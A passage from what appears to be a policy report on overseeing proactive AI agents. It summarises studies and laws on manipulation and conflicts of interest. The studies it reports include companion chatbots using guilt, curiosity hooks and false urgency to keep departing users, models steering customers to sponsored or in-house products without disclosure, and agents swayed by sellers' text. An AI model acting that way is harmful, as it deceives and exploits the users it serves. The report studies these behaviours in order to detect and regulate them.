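The last part has a precedent in advertising. Henning Hohnhold and colleagues at Google showed groups of users different amounts of advertising for weeks, then showed all the groups the same amount (*Focusing on the Long-term*, 2015). Any remaining difference between the groups had to come from what users had learned, including a habit of ignoring ads. The findings led Google to halve the number of ads in mobile search. A provider can use the same method to find out whether frequent messages have taught its users to ignore the agent.

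A holdout group can be small. Suppose half of users achieve their main goal without unrequested messages, and the provider wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 52% with them. If the group with messages is very large, about 5,000 holdout users are enough, which is 0.5% of a million users. The provider should recruit more than that, because some people will leave or ignore surveys. Where users affect one another, it should assign each household or team to a single version. When a company switches on an agent for all its staff, for example, some teams could start with the silent version.

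Users in the holdout group may miss helpful messages. This matters most for serious warnings, which are also too rare for most trials to assess, so the provider should exempt them from random withholding. Withholding restaurant tips and price alerts is easier to justify, because the trial is meant to find out whether they help, and the silent version still answers anything its users ask.

Providers often release a new agent to some customers before others, as OpenAI did with dots. If a provider chooses the early users at random, it can use the people still waiting as a holdout group without taking a feature away from anyone. But the comparison ends once everyone has the agent, often after only a few months. So to detect dependence or lost skill, a provider has to keep some users on the silent version for longer.

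## Checking for manipulation and conflicts of interest

A message can help the user and still be objectionable. Suppose an agent tells the woman with the television that she must claim her $300 refund tonight, although the shop will accept claims for another week. She gets her money, so the message would count as a success in a trial, but the agent used a false deadline to make her act. Suppose it later recommends an extended warranty from a company that pays the agent's provider a commission, and leaves out a cheaper one from a company that pays nothing. Everything in the recommendation may be true, but it serves the provider better than it serves her.

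An overseer needs to ask both how any given message influences the user and for whose benefit, because evidence that answers one question rarely answers the other.

### What makes influence manipulative

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Persuasion appeals openly to a person's judgement, as when an agent tells a user that her internet bill has gone up and another plan costs less. Coercion takes away her acceptable alternatives. The agent would be coercing her if it refused to pay the bill until she switched. Manipulation leaves her alternatives in place but secretly exploits a weakness in how she decides, for example by waiting to suggest the switch until she is tired, because she then agrees to almost anything.

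Manipulation often involves lying, but it doesn't have to. Susser and colleagues describe messages that Uber sent to drivers who were trying to stop work, such as "you're $10 away from making $330!" The sum could be accurate. The message works because people dislike stopping just short of a goal, even one the company picked arbitrarily. An overseer who only checks whether an agent's statements are true would miss this kind of manipulation.

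*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), by the same three scholars, argues that manipulation can cost people money but the deeper harm is to their autonomy. This explains why the false deadline was wrong even though it left the woman $300 better off. She acted on a reason the agent had made up, so the decision was only partly hers.

The definition is harder to apply to an agent than to a company's marketing department. If training rewards the agent whenever a user accepts a suggestion, the agent may learn to make suggestions late at night, even though nobody at the provider chose to target a weakness or knows why the timing works. An overseer who had to prove intent would then have no case. It is more practical to check what the provider rewarded and whether the resulting messages depend on a weakness that the user doesn't know the agent is using.

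### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

The best evidence of such tactics in AI products comes from companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges with the chatbot, then the researchers sent a goodbye and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times for each app, and two people judged whether each reply was manipulative.

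| App | Manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation. Including Flourish lowers it to 31%. The replies ranged from mild complaints that the user was leaving too soon to role-played attempts to hold the user back by force. The study doesn't establish that the companies designed these replies, since a chatbot could have learned clingy behavior from fiction in its training data. But Flourish's result suggests that a companion app can avoid them.

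De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work on people. After a 15-minute chat with a companion called Jessie, 1,161 adults sent a goodbye and received one of six replies at random. Those who got a polite farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. Those who were told that Jessie had one more thing to say stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four tactics also kept people longer than the polite farewell did.

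Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages people sent after every tactic. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people kept writing after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. A provider that measured engagement would have counted all 250 as successes.

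Complaints wouldn't reveal the most effective tactic either. In another experiment, 1,137 adults read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The reply that pretended to grab the user's arm scored 74 out of 100, against 46 for a neutral farewell. The "one more thing" reply, which had held people longest, scored 43, not significantly different from the neutral farewell, although people rated it as more manipulative.

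These experiments probably exaggerate how long people would stay in a chat in everyday use. Participants were paid and instructed to wait for Jessie's reply, and people naturally ask a question when promised one more thing. But the effect was about as large after a five-minute chat as after a fifteen-minute one, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship.

A personal agent has more chances to manipulate users than a companion app, because it can contact them after they have left. An overseer should test every point at which a user tries to reduce contact: declining a suggestion, muting a topic, deleting a memory, disconnecting an account and cancelling a subscription. Two hundred attempts at each are enough for a useful check. If none produces a manipulative reply, as with Flourish, the overseer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1.5% in the situations tested.

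### Hypernudges

A single reply to a goodbye is easy to find and judge. The legal scholar Karen Yeung is concerned with influence that is spread over many small adjustments. Yeung (2017), in *‘Hypernudge’*, contrasts systems that guide people using large amounts of data with the ordinary nudge of putting salad before lasagne in a canteen. The canteen's layout is the same for everyone and stays put. A data-driven system keeps changing what each person sees, through three kinds of feedback:

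- It adjusts a person's options as her behaviour changes.
- It sends data about her back to the company, which can use it for other purposes.
- It adjusts her options again in light of what works on the whole population.

As TIME described it, Muse has close counterparts to all three: its notes on what a user responds to, its hourly files and its pooled lessons. An agent can also start the conversation, which the systems Yeung had in mind mostly could not do. Her article *Hypernudge* is about techniques that steer attention where a designer prefers, and a notification does this more forcefully than the order of search results.

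Yeung concludes that notice and consent can't make such systems legitimate. This objection is strong because a user who agrees to personalised suggestions in September can't know what the agent will have learned about her by March. Yeung's claim that hypernudges are extremely powerful has less support, since personalisation added little to AI persuasion in the short experiments described earlier.

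A hypernudge isn't always manipulative. A navigation app that keeps rerouting a driver around traffic has all three kinds of feedback, and most drivers would be happy to have it explained. Overseers should examine sequences of messages. Thirty reminders about a savings account might each be harmless, but if the agent rewords each one after the user refuses the last, the series amounts to wearing the user down.

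### An agent can stay silent

*Nudge*, by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, answers people who object to nudging with the example of a school canteen director who knows that children tend to take whatever comes first. The director has to put something first. Thaler and Sunstein argue that because no arrangement is neutral, it makes little sense to object to influence as such, and the director may as well choose the arrangement that leaves the children better off.

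This reply works for some of what an agent does. If the woman asks for flights to Chicago, the agent has to list one of them first. If she has told it to warn her about higher bills, it has to word the warning somehow. In such cases an overseer can't require the agent to have no influence, but can require it to order and word things in her interest.

A canteen director has to put food on the counter, and any arrangement will influence what people choose. An agent that nobody has asked for anything can stay silent, so its provider can't defend an unrequested message by saying that some influence was inevitable. The provider has to show that the message was better for the user than silence.

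Thaler and Sunstein could answer that silence influences people too, and they would be partly right. Someone who relies on her agent to watch prices may take its silence to mean there is no better deal. If it tells her about discounts only at shops that pay its provider, its silence about other shops steers her just as its messages do. Silence is a fair baseline only where the user doesn't rely on the agent to speak, or where the agent applies the same rule about when to speak to everyone who might gain from the message.

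*Nudge* also contains a useful test called the publicity principle, which Thaler and Sunstein adapt from the philosopher John Rawls. Under this principle, an organisation shouldn't use a method of influence that it would be unwilling to defend in public. An overseer can apply this to individual messages by writing out the real reason for each choice the agent made. If the agent sent a message now because the refund period ends on Friday, telling the user so would only make the message more convincing. But if it chose the time because the user rarely says no after ten, admitting that would probably ruin the message, which suggests that the message depends on the user not knowing the reason.

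### How money can influence an agent

A *conflict of interest* exists when the provider or a business partner gains from steering the user away from what is best for her. It can exist even if nobody acts in bad faith and no message is ever affected. An overseer should start by asking how the provider makes money, because each source of income rewards different behaviour.

| Source of income | What the provider gains from | What to look for |
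|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Attention to advertisers' products | More messages on topics that attract advertisers |
| Commissions | Completed purchases from partners | Advice to buy when waiting or repairing would do; silence about shops that don't pay |
| The provider's other products | Customers for its shop, cloud storage or apps | The provider's own product as the usual suggestion |
| Subscriptions | Renewals and upgrades | Needless messages that make the agent seem busy; obstacles to leaving |
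| Time spent | Longer and more frequent use | Replies that prolong a conversation; messages after a quiet spell |

Subscriptions are probably the least harmful of these, since a user can cancel when the agent no longer serves her. But they don't remove the conflict, because an agent that rightly stays silent gives its user little reason to renew.

Commissions can distort the decision to send a message, not just its content. In the earlier example, with a benefit $B$ of 4 and a harm $C$ of 1, the agent should speak when the probability of need is above 0.2. Suppose the provider also counts a commission that is worth $m$ on the same scale, and earns it on average from every message, needed or not. The agent then sends a message when

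$$p > \frac{C - m}{B + C}.$$

With $m$ at 0.5, the threshold falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and the user gets up to nine useless messages for each useful one instead of four. Once $m$ reaches 1, the threshold is zero and every message is worth sending. Training an agent to increase sales would push it in the same direction, even if the provider never wrote this formula down.

Some of these incentives already exist in AI products. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it said merchants would pay a fee on each sale and that the fee would not affect which products the chatbot showed. OpenAI began testing advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026.

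*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, August 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), uses Amazon as its main example. Since April 2025, customers have been able to stay in the Amazon app while an Amazon agent buys things for them from other companies' websites. In May 2026, Amazon added this agent to a shopping assistant that draws on a customer's full purchase history. This gives customers more choice, but it also gives Amazon data on what they buy from its competitors and a chance to steer them towards its advertisers. Genasci Smith and colleagues don't provide evidence that Amazon does steer customers. They object that customers can't tell whether it does, because Amazon doesn't explain how the assistant weighs Amazon's products against others.

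Meta makes most of its money from advertising, so its promises about Muse deserve a close reading. Meta says that Muse doesn't share people's conversations, or the data on their virtual machines, with its ad systems. But since 16 December 2025 Meta has used people's chats with its ordinary chatbot, Meta AI, to choose the ads and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram. It left out the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea at first, and it says that it doesn't use chats about subjects such as health, religion or politics for ads. People can talk to both assistants in WhatsApp, so whether someone gets holiday ads after asking for help with a holiday could depend on which assistant she asked.

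The promise about Muse also limits only what the ad systems learn from Muse, not what Muse recommends. Meta's launch announcement describes a checkout system run by the payments company Stripe but doesn't state whether Meta earns anything when Muse buys something. An overseer should get written answers on whether it does, whether any payment affects Muse's suggestions, and whether shops that use Meta's tracking tools report Muse's purchases to Meta's ad systems.

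### How readily models favour a sponsor

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act on an incentive to favour sponsors. Each of 23 models played a travel site's booking assistant, with instructions that encouraged but didn't require it to favour airlines that paid the site a commission. When a customer asked for a flight, the model could recommend either a sponsored one or a similar one at about half the price.

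Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Newer models may behave differently, but three of the findings bear on how anyone should test them:

- Models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. A personal agent with access to email would have a much better idea of what its user can afford.
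- When a customer asked to book a particular unsponsored flight, many models brought up a sponsored alternative. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight, but on average the models failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time.
- Telling a model to act only in the customer's interest didn't always help. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even with that instruction.

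The last finding means that an overseer shouldn't accept a line in the agent's instructions about putting users first as evidence that it does.

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the study with 12 models, ten of which were new to it. Those ten recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, but only 1.0% of the time when the customer first asked for a neutral table comparing the options. That is an easy remedy for someone using a chatbot, but a person who receives an unrequested suggestion has no chance to ask for a table first, so the provider would have to include the comparison in the message. The remedy also requires a better option to compare. In another test, the researchers told the models to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high interest. The same ten models promoted one to a customer in financial trouble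 in 96% of cases.

A chatbot told to promote sponsored products can change what people choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular readers choose an e-book to keep, after secretly marking a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When an ordinary search page placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. When a chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did, which was not a significant difference. When a chatbot was instructed to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% did. The chat format had little effect on its own, so the increase came mainly from the persuasion.

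Only 22% of the people the chatbot tried to persuade reported noticing any bias. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide what it was doing, it was less effective (40.7% chose a sponsored book), but only 15% noticed. Overseers who rely on user complaints will therefore miss most steering of this kind.

The harm in this experiment was small. The sponsored books were chosen at random and were no worse than the others. People who had used different versions were about equally willing to keep their book rather than take a dollar. An equally persuasive agent could do far more damage by promoting a bad insurance policy.

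### Bias that nobody asked for

In all of those experiments, the researchers told the model about a sponsor or instructed it to promote certain products. A model can also favour its own company without any such instruction. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 programming tasks that required an outside service, such as cloud storage, for which several companies offered comparable options. It compared ten models connected to one of those companies with three that had no such connection.

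Six of the ten chose their own company's services significantly more often than the unconnected models did, by up to 18.8 percentage points. When models worked as agents on projects with several files, the gap reached 39.2 points. In the most extreme case, an agent that had picked its company's service for the first file also used that company in 90% of later files where the earlier choice was irrelevant. The study doesn't establish why, but a company's model may have seen more of that company's documentation during training. Choosing a cloud service differs from choosing a restaurant, but a personal agent also makes chains of decisions, and its first choice of shop or calendar could determine many later ones.

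An agent can even end up serving a company that has no relationship with its provider. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an outside seller that could change only the text about its own product and couldn't see the user's data or alter the agent. The researchers ran 144 decisions twice in each of three simulated settings for proactive agents, once with neutral text and once with text written to influence the agent. GPT-5 was the agent, and six models took turns playing the user.

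| Setting | Users who chose the seller's product, neutral text | With text aimed at the agent |
|---|---|---|
| PARE | 9.5% | 86.9% |
| TGL | 15.9% | 62.8% |
| ProPerSim | 27.0% | 60.6% |

The product always met the user's basic requirements, but users still chose it less often when it was worse or more expensive than the alternatives. The agent's own knowledge of the user helped the seller most, even though the seller never saw the user's private notes. When the researchers replayed proposals from one setting, simulated users accepted 56% of those that merely promoted the product, 91% of those that correctly linked it to something in the notes, and none that matched it to the wrong requirements.

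In 25 longer conversations, some of them about joining an event or taking on unpaid work, the number in which users fully agreed to the seller's goal rose from two (8%) to six (24%). With so few cases, the size of the increase is very uncertain. All the users were simulated, and real people might be harder to win over. But the experiment shows that a provider can't assume its agent is impartial just because the provider has no financial interest in a sale. It also has to test what happens when sellers write for the agent instead of the customer.

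### The paired test

Wang and colleagues compared the same situations with and without the seller's influence. An overseer can use the same design, in five steps, to look for a provider's influence.

1. **Collect situations.** Each contains a user's needs, the agent's memory of her and the options on the market. Some should favour the provider's product and others should favour a competitor's. Independent raters decide which option is best before anyone runs the agent.
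2. **Run each situation twice.** Everything stays the same except the provider's interest.
3. **Record the whole decision.** This includes whether the agent sent a message, what it suggested, what it left out and how it worded the suggestion.
4. **Compare the two runs** of each situation.
5. **Judge the changes blind.** Where the suggestions differ, raters who don't know which is which decide which one serves the user better.

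The second step is the difficult one, because the interest may lie in the agent's instructions or in what it learned in training. The auditor can delete the instructions, but that won't remove an interest learned in training. To test for that, the auditor should swap the brand names, so that the provider's product carries a competitor's brand but keeps its own price and features. The auditor can also run a model from an unconnected company, as Catal and colleagues did, which helps to separate favouritism from popularity, since any model might recommend the best-known service.

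Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 situations, and the agent suggests the provider's product in 34% of them with the interest present and 22% without it. The pairs might look like this:

| | Suggested without the interest | Not suggested without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Suggested with the interest** | 200 | 140 | 340 |
| **Not suggested with it** | 20 | 640 | 660 |
| **Total** | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

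The interest added the product in 140 cases and removed it in 20, a net effect of 12 percentage points. Only these 160 changed pairs carry information about the effect. If $b$ is the number of additions, $c$ the number of removals and $n$ the number of pairs, the 95% confidence interval is

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n},$$

which runs from 9.6 to 14.4 points. With two unrelated sets of 1,000 situations, it would run from about 8 to 16, so pairing makes the test considerably more precise.

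A language model can give different answers to the same question, so some of the 160 changes will be due to chance. To measure this, the auditor can run the version without the interest twice. If the two runs differ in 40 cases, 20 in each direction, chance could account for the 20 removals and about 20 of the 140 additions, but not the rest.

The 12-point average doesn't show whether users are worse off. Suppose the raters had judged the provider's product worse than a competitor's in 400 of the situations. The agent suggested the provider's product in 20 of those without the interest and in 100 with it, an increase from 5% to 25%. Suggestions in the other 600 situations rose from 200 to 240, or from 33% to 40%. Two thirds of the extra suggestions therefore went to people who would have done better with the competitor's product.

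If users follow half of those 80 suggestions and each costs them $15 more than the better option, they lose $600 in total, or 60 cents per situation. No single user would sue over 60 cents, but 10 million users who each face one such situation a month would together lose $72 million a year.

The overseer should set the pass mark in advance. One reasonable rule is that the provider's interest may not raise its product's share of suggestions by more than two percentage points when that product is the worse option. If chance alone changed 40 of 1,000 pairs, evenly in both directions, the confidence interval would be about 1.2 percentage points either side of zero, so 1,000 situations of this type would be enough to check the rule.

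An auditor of a proactive agent also has to check what the agent leaves out. The auditor could write pairs of test situations in which the user could make the same saving, offered in one version by a company that pays the agent's provider and in the other by a company that doesn't. If the agent reports 80% of the savings from companies that pay and 50% of the savings from those that don't, it is withholding help for money, even if all its suggestions are good. An auditor who looked only at the messages the agent sent would miss this.

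Small measurement mistakes can hide a large bias. Auditors will probably use a language model to classify thousands of replies, as Maier and colleagues did. In their first attempt, the classifier reached its length limit before it could answer, and the rate of sponsored recommendations appeared to be 4.7%, although the original study implied about 65%. Auditors should read a random sample of replies by hand and publish both their code and a description of their method.

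A clean result doesn't rule out manipulation. An agent that uses false deadlines to sell everyone's products equally would still pass, so the tests at points of exit have to be separate.

### A duty of loyalty

Several legal scholars want to make companies responsible for such conflicts through a duty of loyalty, like the one a lawyer owes a client. Jack Balkin of Yale made an influential case for this in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). A fiduciary must legally act in another person's interests because that person has to trust them. Balkin argued that people depend on digital companies in a similar way. They reveal sensitive information, they can't see what the company does with it, and the company presents itself as trustworthy. He would let companies earn money from advertising but forbid them to win people's trust and then use their data against them.

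Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed the idea in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). Their version would forbid companies from processing data or designing products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. Including design is important for agents because the duty would then cover programming an agent to message a user when she is tired, as well as any misuse of her data.

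Genasci Smith and colleagues apply the duty to AI agents. It would fall on the companies that build and run an agent, since software can't own assets or pay damages, and it would require at least four things:

- Disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent's decisions.
- Don't steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially harm their interests.
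- Use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to something else.
- Get her explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

They think disclosure alone is not enough, partly because a user never sees the options the agent rejected. A later section covers how well disclosure works. Their proposal would need new legislation or regulation. It would apply only when the agent acts for a user under authority she has delegated to it, starting with sectors such as health care and finance.

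That scope is poorly suited to unrequested messages. If the woman asks her agent to find a warranty, she has clearly delegated something, but if the agent suggests one without being asked, the provider could argue that she had delegated nothing and that it owed her no loyalty. For a proactive agent, the duty of loyalty should begin when the user gives the agent continuing access to her accounts, because she then starts to rely on its judgement.

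Lina Khan and David Pozen set out the main objections in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). One is that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, who may profit when users lose. Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that health care and finance already balance such duties, and sometimes put patients and clients first. This reply seems at least partly right, because a board does not betray its shareholders by obeying a statute.

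Khan and Pozen's other main objection, which is more serious, is that a real duty of loyalty would threaten the whole business of a company that depends on targeted advertising, while a duty mild enough for the company to accept might change very little. They also worry that a weak duty would make stronger measures, such as breaking up dominant companies or banning certain business models, seem unnecessary. Balkin would allow advertising, so the objection applies more strongly to his proposal than to a rule that bans specific conflicts. An overseer who can't restrict a provider's business model can still forbid commissions on anything the agent suggests without being asked.

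"Best interests" is also vague. One user wants the cheapest flight and another wants the shortest, and a provider could use its duty of loyalty to justify pestering a user about her drinking for her own good. Loyalty to the user can also hurt other people, such as when an agent negotiates hard for her or keeps notes on her friends' weak points. The duty therefore has to operate within the goals the user has set, and alongside separate protections for everyone else.

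The duty will have little effect if nobody can detect breaches. Genasci Smith and colleagues acknowledge that users won't notice most steering and that each will lose too little to go to court. A regulator could make the duty enforceable by requiring providers to run the paired test before launch and after each major update, and to submit the individual results as well as the averages. A provider that failed the test would have to remove the conflict or stop the agent from raising that kind of product unasked.

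## Finding the laws that apply

A duty of loyalty would mostly need new legislation, but existing laws limit what a proactive agent may send. Few were written with unrequested messages in mind. Which ones apply depends on what the message promotes, what data the agent used, how the message reaches the user and whether the agent behaves like a companion. For example, an advertisement may need the user's prior consent if it is sent as a text message but not if it is sent as an app notification. An overseer should therefore establish these facts for each type of message before looking up the law. Unless marked otherwise, the rules below are in force as of early December 2026.

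### The EU's bans on manipulation and exploitation

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, bans nine practices, including manipulation and exploiting vulnerability. Those two bans took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. A company that breaks either can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

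The ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), has several conditions, and Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a law firm's summary, stresses that a practice must meet all of them:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The aim or effect is to distort a person's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
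- She makes a decision she would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm to her or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The last condition excludes most of what an agent might do wrong. The false deadline deceived the woman with the television, but it hurried her into claiming her refund, which left her better off, so the ban doesn't apply. The Commission's guidelines on the bans, published in February 2025, give the much more serious example of a wellbeing chatbot that pushes people to exercise without rest or water until someone has a heart attack.

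The guidelines extend the ban to systems that learned manipulative techniques in training, even if nobody at the company intended it. So an overseer who finds that an agent has learned to send offers when users are tired doesn't have to prove that anyone planned it. But the overseer still has to show significant harm, and a few dollars lost by each of a million users may not qualify.

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability, again only where this distorts the person's behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. The vulnerability must come from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban therefore covers someone deep in debt but, according to the guidelines, not someone who is merely lonely, because anyone can be lonely. Exploiting loneliness could still break the ban on manipulation, but its exclusion here is a significant gap for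 agents that can detect when a user has had a bad week.

### The EU's duty to disclose that a message comes from an AI

Article 50(1) of the AI Act applies to far more messages, because it doesn't require harm. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that a human doesn't have to start the interaction, so the duty can apply to proactive agents, but the system must be capable of a two-way exchange. The duty covers Google's CC because users can reply to its morning email, but it might not cover a briefing that nobody could answer, just as it doesn't cover recommendation systems.

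For an agent, the guidelines ask for more than a single notice at sign-up:

- The agent should identify itself to its user at every new interaction and at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation.
- When it contacts anyone else, it should disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting.
- It must disclose its nature whenever someone asks, or seems likely to be confused about it.
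- Periodic reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier situations, including health advice, emotional distress, possible dependence and cases where people need to stay aware of what an agent is doing.

Elsewhere, the same guidelines accept one prominent notice as enough in most cases, and warn that people stop noticing banners they see too often. It isn't entirely clear how this fits with disclosure at every new interaction. A small, permanent AI label on each message would probably satisfy both. Neither the word "assistant" alone nor a line in the terms and conditions would be enough.

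The duty to disclose whom an agent is acting for helps bystanders. If a dot emails volunteers to rearrange their shifts, they should learn that an AI wrote to them and that it works for the organiser. Meta's instruction that Muse must never call itself an AI in voice mode would be very hard to reconcile with these rules if Meta offered Muse in the EU. Providers can skip the notice where the interaction is obviously with an AI, but the Commission limits this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left" and doesn't allow it for products open to vulnerable members of the public who might be confused.

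The European Commission's guidelines on AI transparency don't bind courts, and the transparency duty never depended on them. Under the Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the guidelines were to apply only after formal adoption in all languages. By 5 November, the Commission's page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) described them as adopted and offered 23 language versions.

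A provider also can't rely on the extra time the EU granted in July for machine-readable marking of AI-generated content. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, explains that the delay covered only this marking, and only for systems already on the market before 2 August. The delay ended on 2 December 2026. Breaking the transparency duties can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026).

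Article 50 doesn't require the agent to disclose why it sent a message or who paid for it, so an agent could label every message correctly and still recommend only its provider's partners.

### The EU's data protection and marketing rules

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) probably constrains a proactive agent more than the AI Act does, because it applies before the agent has sent anything. It covers any use of personal data, including *profiling* (automatically evaluating someone's characteristics, such as her health, interests or reliability). A provider needs a legal basis for each purpose. Permission to read email to find scheduling conflicts doesn't necessarily allow the agent to read it for signs of a drinking problem.

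Health data needs a stronger justification, which for a consumer product usually means explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice interprets this category broadly. In a 2022 case about officials' declarations of interests, it held that data is sensitive if someone can infer sensitive information from it. In 2024, it treated orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data. So if an agent infers from a user's late-night browsing that she is depressed, it is very likely handling health data, even if she never mentioned her health and the inference is wrong.

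The right to object is especially useful against persuasion profiles. If a user objects to direct marketing, she doesn't have to give a reason, and the provider must stop using her data for that marketing and any related profiling. Her right is weaker when the message isn't marketing and the provider relies on its *legitimate interests*, one of the legal bases in the GDPR. She must then give reasons relating to her own situation, and the provider may continue if it has compelling reasons that override hers.

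Article 22 of the GDPR, the rule on automated decisions, is narrower than people often think. It restricts decisions made without human involvement only if they have legal or similarly significant effects, as when someone is refused a loan. An agent's decision to book a medical appointment might qualify, but deciding to send a restaurant recommendation at six o'clock clearly doesn't.

Bystanders have rights under the GDPR too. The GDPR exempts a person who keeps notes on friends for purely personal reasons, but not a company that supplies the means of doing so. A provider that builds a profile of a dinner guest would have to identify a legal basis and, in most cases, inform the guest. A provider probably couldn't do this for everyone in a user's inbox, which is a good reason not to build the profiles.

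The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 generally requires companies to get consent before sending direct marketing by email or text message. An exception covers existing customers, but only for the company's own similar products and only if the customer can easily opt out. A provider therefore can't use the exception to promote a partner's insurance.

It is less clear whether the rule covers notifications in an agent's own app. In 2021 the Court of Justice applied it to ads shown among real messages in an email inbox, because the ads reached people directly and looked like emails. A paid suggestion among genuine reminders in a thread is arguably similar. A cautious provider would get consent in both cases.

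The directive also requires consent before a company accesses information on a user's device, unless the access is strictly necessary for a service the user explicitly requested. A provider whose agent reads private messages through notifications or screenshots would struggle to meet this requirement if the user had turned on that access for another task.

### EU consumer law and the planned Digital Fairness Act

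For messages that sell something, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers much of what the AI Act leaves out, and it doesn't require significant harm. Three of its rules bear directly on agents:

- A company misleads consumers if it hides the commercial purpose of a message and this is likely to affect what they buy. An undisclosed commission can break this rule.
- A company may not falsely claim that an offer is about to end in order to rush someone into a decision.
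- Persistent, unwanted solicitation by email or other remote media is always unfair, with an exception for enforcing contractual obligations.

The directive also treats it as aggressive to knowingly exploit a misfortune serious enough to impair someone's judgement. It bans undisclosed paid placement in search results too, but that rule concerns answers to a consumer's own search, so it doesn't obviously cover a suggestion she never asked for. The directive applies only to commercial practices, so it doesn't cover an agent that nags its user to exercise for no one's profit, even if she finds it unbearable.

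The Commission wants to fill some of these gaps with a Digital Fairness Act, covering manipulative interface design, addictive features and unfair personalisation. It consulted the public in 2025, and its work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The Act won't bind anyone unless the European Parliament and national governments agree on a text. An overseer can use the plans to anticipate regulation, but not to judge whether an agent is legal today.

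### Federal consumer law in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act or the GDPR. The broadest rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce.

A practice, including an omission, is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. The FTC's guides on endorsements call for disclosing payments that people wouldn't expect and that would affect how much weight they give a recommendation. An agent that presents a paid suggestion as impartial advice therefore creates a clear legal risk.

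Unfairness is harder to prove. The practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury, consumers must be unable to reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it. But under long-standing FTC policy, a small harm to many people can be substantial. In the earlier example, an agent's bias cost each user 60 cents a month and all users together $72 million a year. The harm to each person is too small for the EU's ban on manipulation to apply, but the total could well count as substantial injury under the FTC Act.

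In 2023 the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the FTC accused it of sharing users' health information with Facebook and other companies for advertising, despite promising to keep it private. The provider of a personal agent would risk the same charge if it promised privacy and then told a paying clinic that a user was distressed.

The main weakness of Section 5 is that it usually works after the fact. It doesn't require anyone to get an agent approved, and the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 alone. To seek fines, the FTC must either obtain an order that the company then breaks or rely on a more specific rule.

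### The state investigation of Muse

State attorneys general enforce their own consumer protection laws, and these produced the first major investigation of a proactive agent. Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, announced on 23 November 2026 that he was leading a group of states investigating Muse. Vikram (2026), in *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent*, sets out the contents of the official release. Knudsen's office sent Meta a civil investigative demand, a formal request for documents that can precede a lawsuit. It asks for every document on:

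- how Meta uses the data of people who use Muse
- the creation of any profile or page "for every person in the user's life"
- the use of Muse by minors
- how well Meta's age verification works

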